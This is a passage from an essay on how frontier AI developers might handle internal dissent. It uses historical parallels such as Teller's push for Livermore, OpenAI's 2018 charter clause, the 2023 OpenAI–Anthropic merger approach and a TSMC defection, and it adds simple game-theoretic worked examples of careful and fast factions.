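Anthropic has given up more power than OpenAI did with its superalignment promise, because it has written the trust's power into its charter and can't simply ignore it. But the arrangement mainly protects the company's mission from its investors, and does much less for an employee who thinks the founders are making a mistake. Trustees also need to know what the company is doing to use their powers well. Lazzaro reports that Helen Toner, a member of the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, said he had not told the board about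 ChatGPT's release and had repeatedly misinformed it about safety processes. Two later directors disagreed, and said they had found him "highly forthcoming".

### A second weapons laboratory

The best-known case of giving a dissenter a separate unit comes from nuclear weapons research, and that dissenter wanted to go faster. During the war, the physicist Edward Teller was supposed to work on calculations for the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos. He preferred to study the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that nobody yet knew how to build. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, let him run a small group to work on it. A British team that included the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs took over the calculations.

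After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, Teller wanted more than a small group working on the hydrogen bomb. In early 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable. That September Norris Bradbury, by then the director of Los Alamos, chose someone else to lead the programme to build it, and Teller soon left. He lobbied widely in Washington for a second laboratory, arguing that Los Alamos was too slow.

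The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, at first refused. Its scientific advisers, under Oppenheimer, thought a new laboratory would take scarce people away from Los Alamos. Teller, like Rotblat, could not build bombs privately, but he won over the Air Force, which showed interest in paying for a laboratory itself, and the commission gave way. The laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952. Teller had nearly pulled out that summer because the commission would not say clearly that Livermore would work on hydrogen bombs, and he joined only after it did.

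The American lead didn't pass to an outsider, because both laboratories worked for the same commission and its secrets and materials stayed inside the state. Anything Livermore discovered added to the lead. If Teller had been able to found a company, it could have sold its designs to others or refused to share them with Los Alamos.

Livermore was founded partly on the complaint that Los Alamos was working too slowly, but early results gave that complaint little support. Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, two months after Livermore opened. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and the first left much of its test tower standing. Livermore did better later, notably with a warhead small enough for submarine missiles.

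The government now paid for two sets of designers, computers and test crews, often competing to supply the same weapon. Some of this duplication was useful, because people at each laboratory could find mistakes in the other's designs. But each laboratory also needed new designs and tests to justify its budget, which created pressure to build. Teller became one of the most prominent opponents of a ban on nuclear testing. The American stockpile grew from roughly 1,000 weapons in 1952 to about 31,000 in the late 1960s. Rivalry with the Soviet Union and demand from the armed forces would have caused much of that growth anyway, so nobody can say how much Livermore added.

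An AI project that copied this solution would keep dissenters who want to move faster by letting them compete inside it. That might protect its lead over outsiders but undermine one of the main reasons for wanting a single project, which is to avoid a race. A separate unit for cautious dissenters would add less pressure to race, but it would also have fewer outside supporters. Livermore survived its early failures partly because the Air Force and members of Congress wanted it. A unit that only the leadership supports can be closed or merged when money or time is short. Google, for example, owned both Google Brain and DeepMind for nine years, then merged them in April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

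### Coming back together

Accommodation might also work after a split, if the leader and its former staff could reunite. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and help it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

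The clause would help most when a race was most dangerous, but OpenAI would judge whether the other project qualifies. People who have just lost a colleague over values and trust are unlikely to agree that the colleague's company has the right values. The clause also depends on everyone being able to see who is ahead. With OpenAI and Anthropic as close as they were in September 2026, each could have argued that the other should stop.

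OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to reuniting in November 2023, when OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and approached Anthropic about a merger. Amodei rejected it, which Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) takes as a sign of Anthropic's commitment to independent research. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, later testified that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles. A merger would certainly have been difficult, because most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Anthropic had recently taken money from Amazon and Google, which compete with Microsoft.

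Three years earlier, Amodei had asked to report directly to the board. He turned down the merger even though it could have put him in charge of the whole company. By then he had a company of his own with people who had chosen to work for him, so E was far higher than in 2020. The offer also came from directors who might lose their seats within a week, as most of them did. A leader probably has to give up much less to keep a dissenter before she leaves than to bring her back afterward.

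### Two factions in one developer

A developer that is 24 months ahead of everyone else might have two factions on its staff. The careful faction thinks that training the next system without a year of testing could end in catastrophe. The fast faction thinks that a year's pause would let somebody reckless take the lead, which would be just as bad. Each is sincerely convinced that the other's plan would be a disaster.

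**Free exit.** Suppose the leadership pauses development for a year, and the fast faction leaves in response to found a rival. In the earlier worked example, a spinoff that started 24 months behind closed the gap by 0.75 months each month and caught up in 32 months. With the leader paused, the spinoff closes the gap by 1.75 months each month, so it is only three months behind when the pause ends. It catches up four months later, after 16 months in all.

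Suppose instead that the leadership presses on and the careful faction leaves. If that faction could build as quickly as the fast one but spends a third of its effort on testing, it closes the gap by only about a sixth of a month each month and needs 12 years to catch up. It could go faster by being less careful, but then it would be carrying out the plan it left to avoid. So if staff are free to leave, someone carries out the fast plan whichever side the leadership takes.

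If nobody can leave and compete, the leadership can pause and stay ahead, though the quarrel will still slow the developer down. If 40% of the staff work at half effort and progress falls by the full 20%, the developer loses 4.8 months of its lead over two years and has plenty left. The greater danger is that the losing faction will try to take over the leadership, because that is now the only way to stop what it considers a catastrophe. A few people may leak secrets instead, as Theodore Hall did at Los Alamos. There is also no other company at the frontier trying the right plan if the leadership has chosen the wrong one.

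Suppose an AI developer has a careful faction and a fast one, and each values having its own plan carried out in full at 1 and having the other's carried out at 0. Leaving is worth 0.3 to the careful faction and 0.5 to the fast one. If the value of authority is proportional to the share held, the leadership can keep both factions by giving the careful one between 0.3 and 0.5 of the authority and the fast one the rest. Even if divided control wastes 0.1 through delays and duplicated work, the remaining 0.9 covers the 0.8 that the two factions need in total.

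The arrangement fails if leaving is too attractive. If investors raise the value of leaving to 0.8 for the fast faction, the two factions together need 1.1, and no division can keep both. The leadership might still keep them by making it a little harder to leave, for instance with large unvested shareholdings. Restricting exit and accommodating dissenters can work together, because a leader that has done some of one needs less of the other.

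The assumption about how much half of the authority is worth to each faction is the weak point. Someone who thinks the next system might kill everyone is not much reassured if her colleagues train it with only half of the chips. If half of the authority is worth just 0.2 to each faction, both leave, even though neither has a very good alternative. A mutual veto doesn't help much, because nothing happens when the factions disagree, and the careful faction wanted that outcome from the start.

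A better compromise would use each faction's confidence that it is right. The factions could agree in advance on a set of tests, run by people both trust, and train the next system only if the current one passes. If the careful faction is 80% sure the current system will fail and the fast faction is 80% sure it will pass, each values the agreement at 0.8. The total of 1.6 is far more than they need to stay. They may fall out again when the results arrive, and the losing faction may decide the tests were bad. But for a dispute about facts, this looks much more promising than dividing the chips.

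### Command, exit and a lasting lead

The thought experiment suggests that a leader can have at most two of three things: undivided command, staff who are free to leave, and a lasting lead. If command is undivided and staff are free to leave, the losing faction leaves and competes. To keep its lead, the leader has to either stop staff from leaving, as the Manhattan Project largely did, or share power.

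Good examples of organizations that kept a long lead by sharing power with dissenters who were free to leave and compete are hard to find, and no frontier AI developer has yet done it. Livermore is only a partial example, because Teller could never have built bombs outside the state and so could not have left to compete.

The claim also has counterexamples. A leader whose staff mostly agree with it can have all three. So can a leader whose dissenters, like Jacob Coxon, object to the race itself, because they won't join it when they leave.

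The most important counterexample is a leader with computing power that no departing group could match. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is almost nine times what Safe Superintelligence, the richest of the later breakaways, has raised. If this gap keeps growing, a leader may be able to overrule its dissenters, let them go and stay ahead of them indefinitely.

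A defender of the claim could reply that such a leader has still closed the exit, through its advantage in chips rather than through contracts. That is true if "open exit" means being able to leave and compete successfully, but then the claim means little more than that a leader will lose its lead if its former staff can take it. A more useful definition of "open exit" is that people are legally and financially free to leave and found a rival. Under that definition the claim is sometimes false, and how often depends mainly on how scarce computing power is. A newcomer with enough money could rent chips as Anthropic does, so Anthropic's advantage over a breakaway may last only until investors are willing to fund another company like it.

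In one real case, Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, left after losing out on a promotion. He later joined Samsung, which caught up with TSMC for one generation of chips. TSMC then pulled ahead again, helped by enormous spending on factories. The parallel is imperfect because his grievance was not about strategy, he joined an established company, and TSMC had a noncompete and took him to court, so he was only partly free to join a rival. But the case shows that a leader can lose an important person to a rival, lose its lead for a while and get it back without sharing command.
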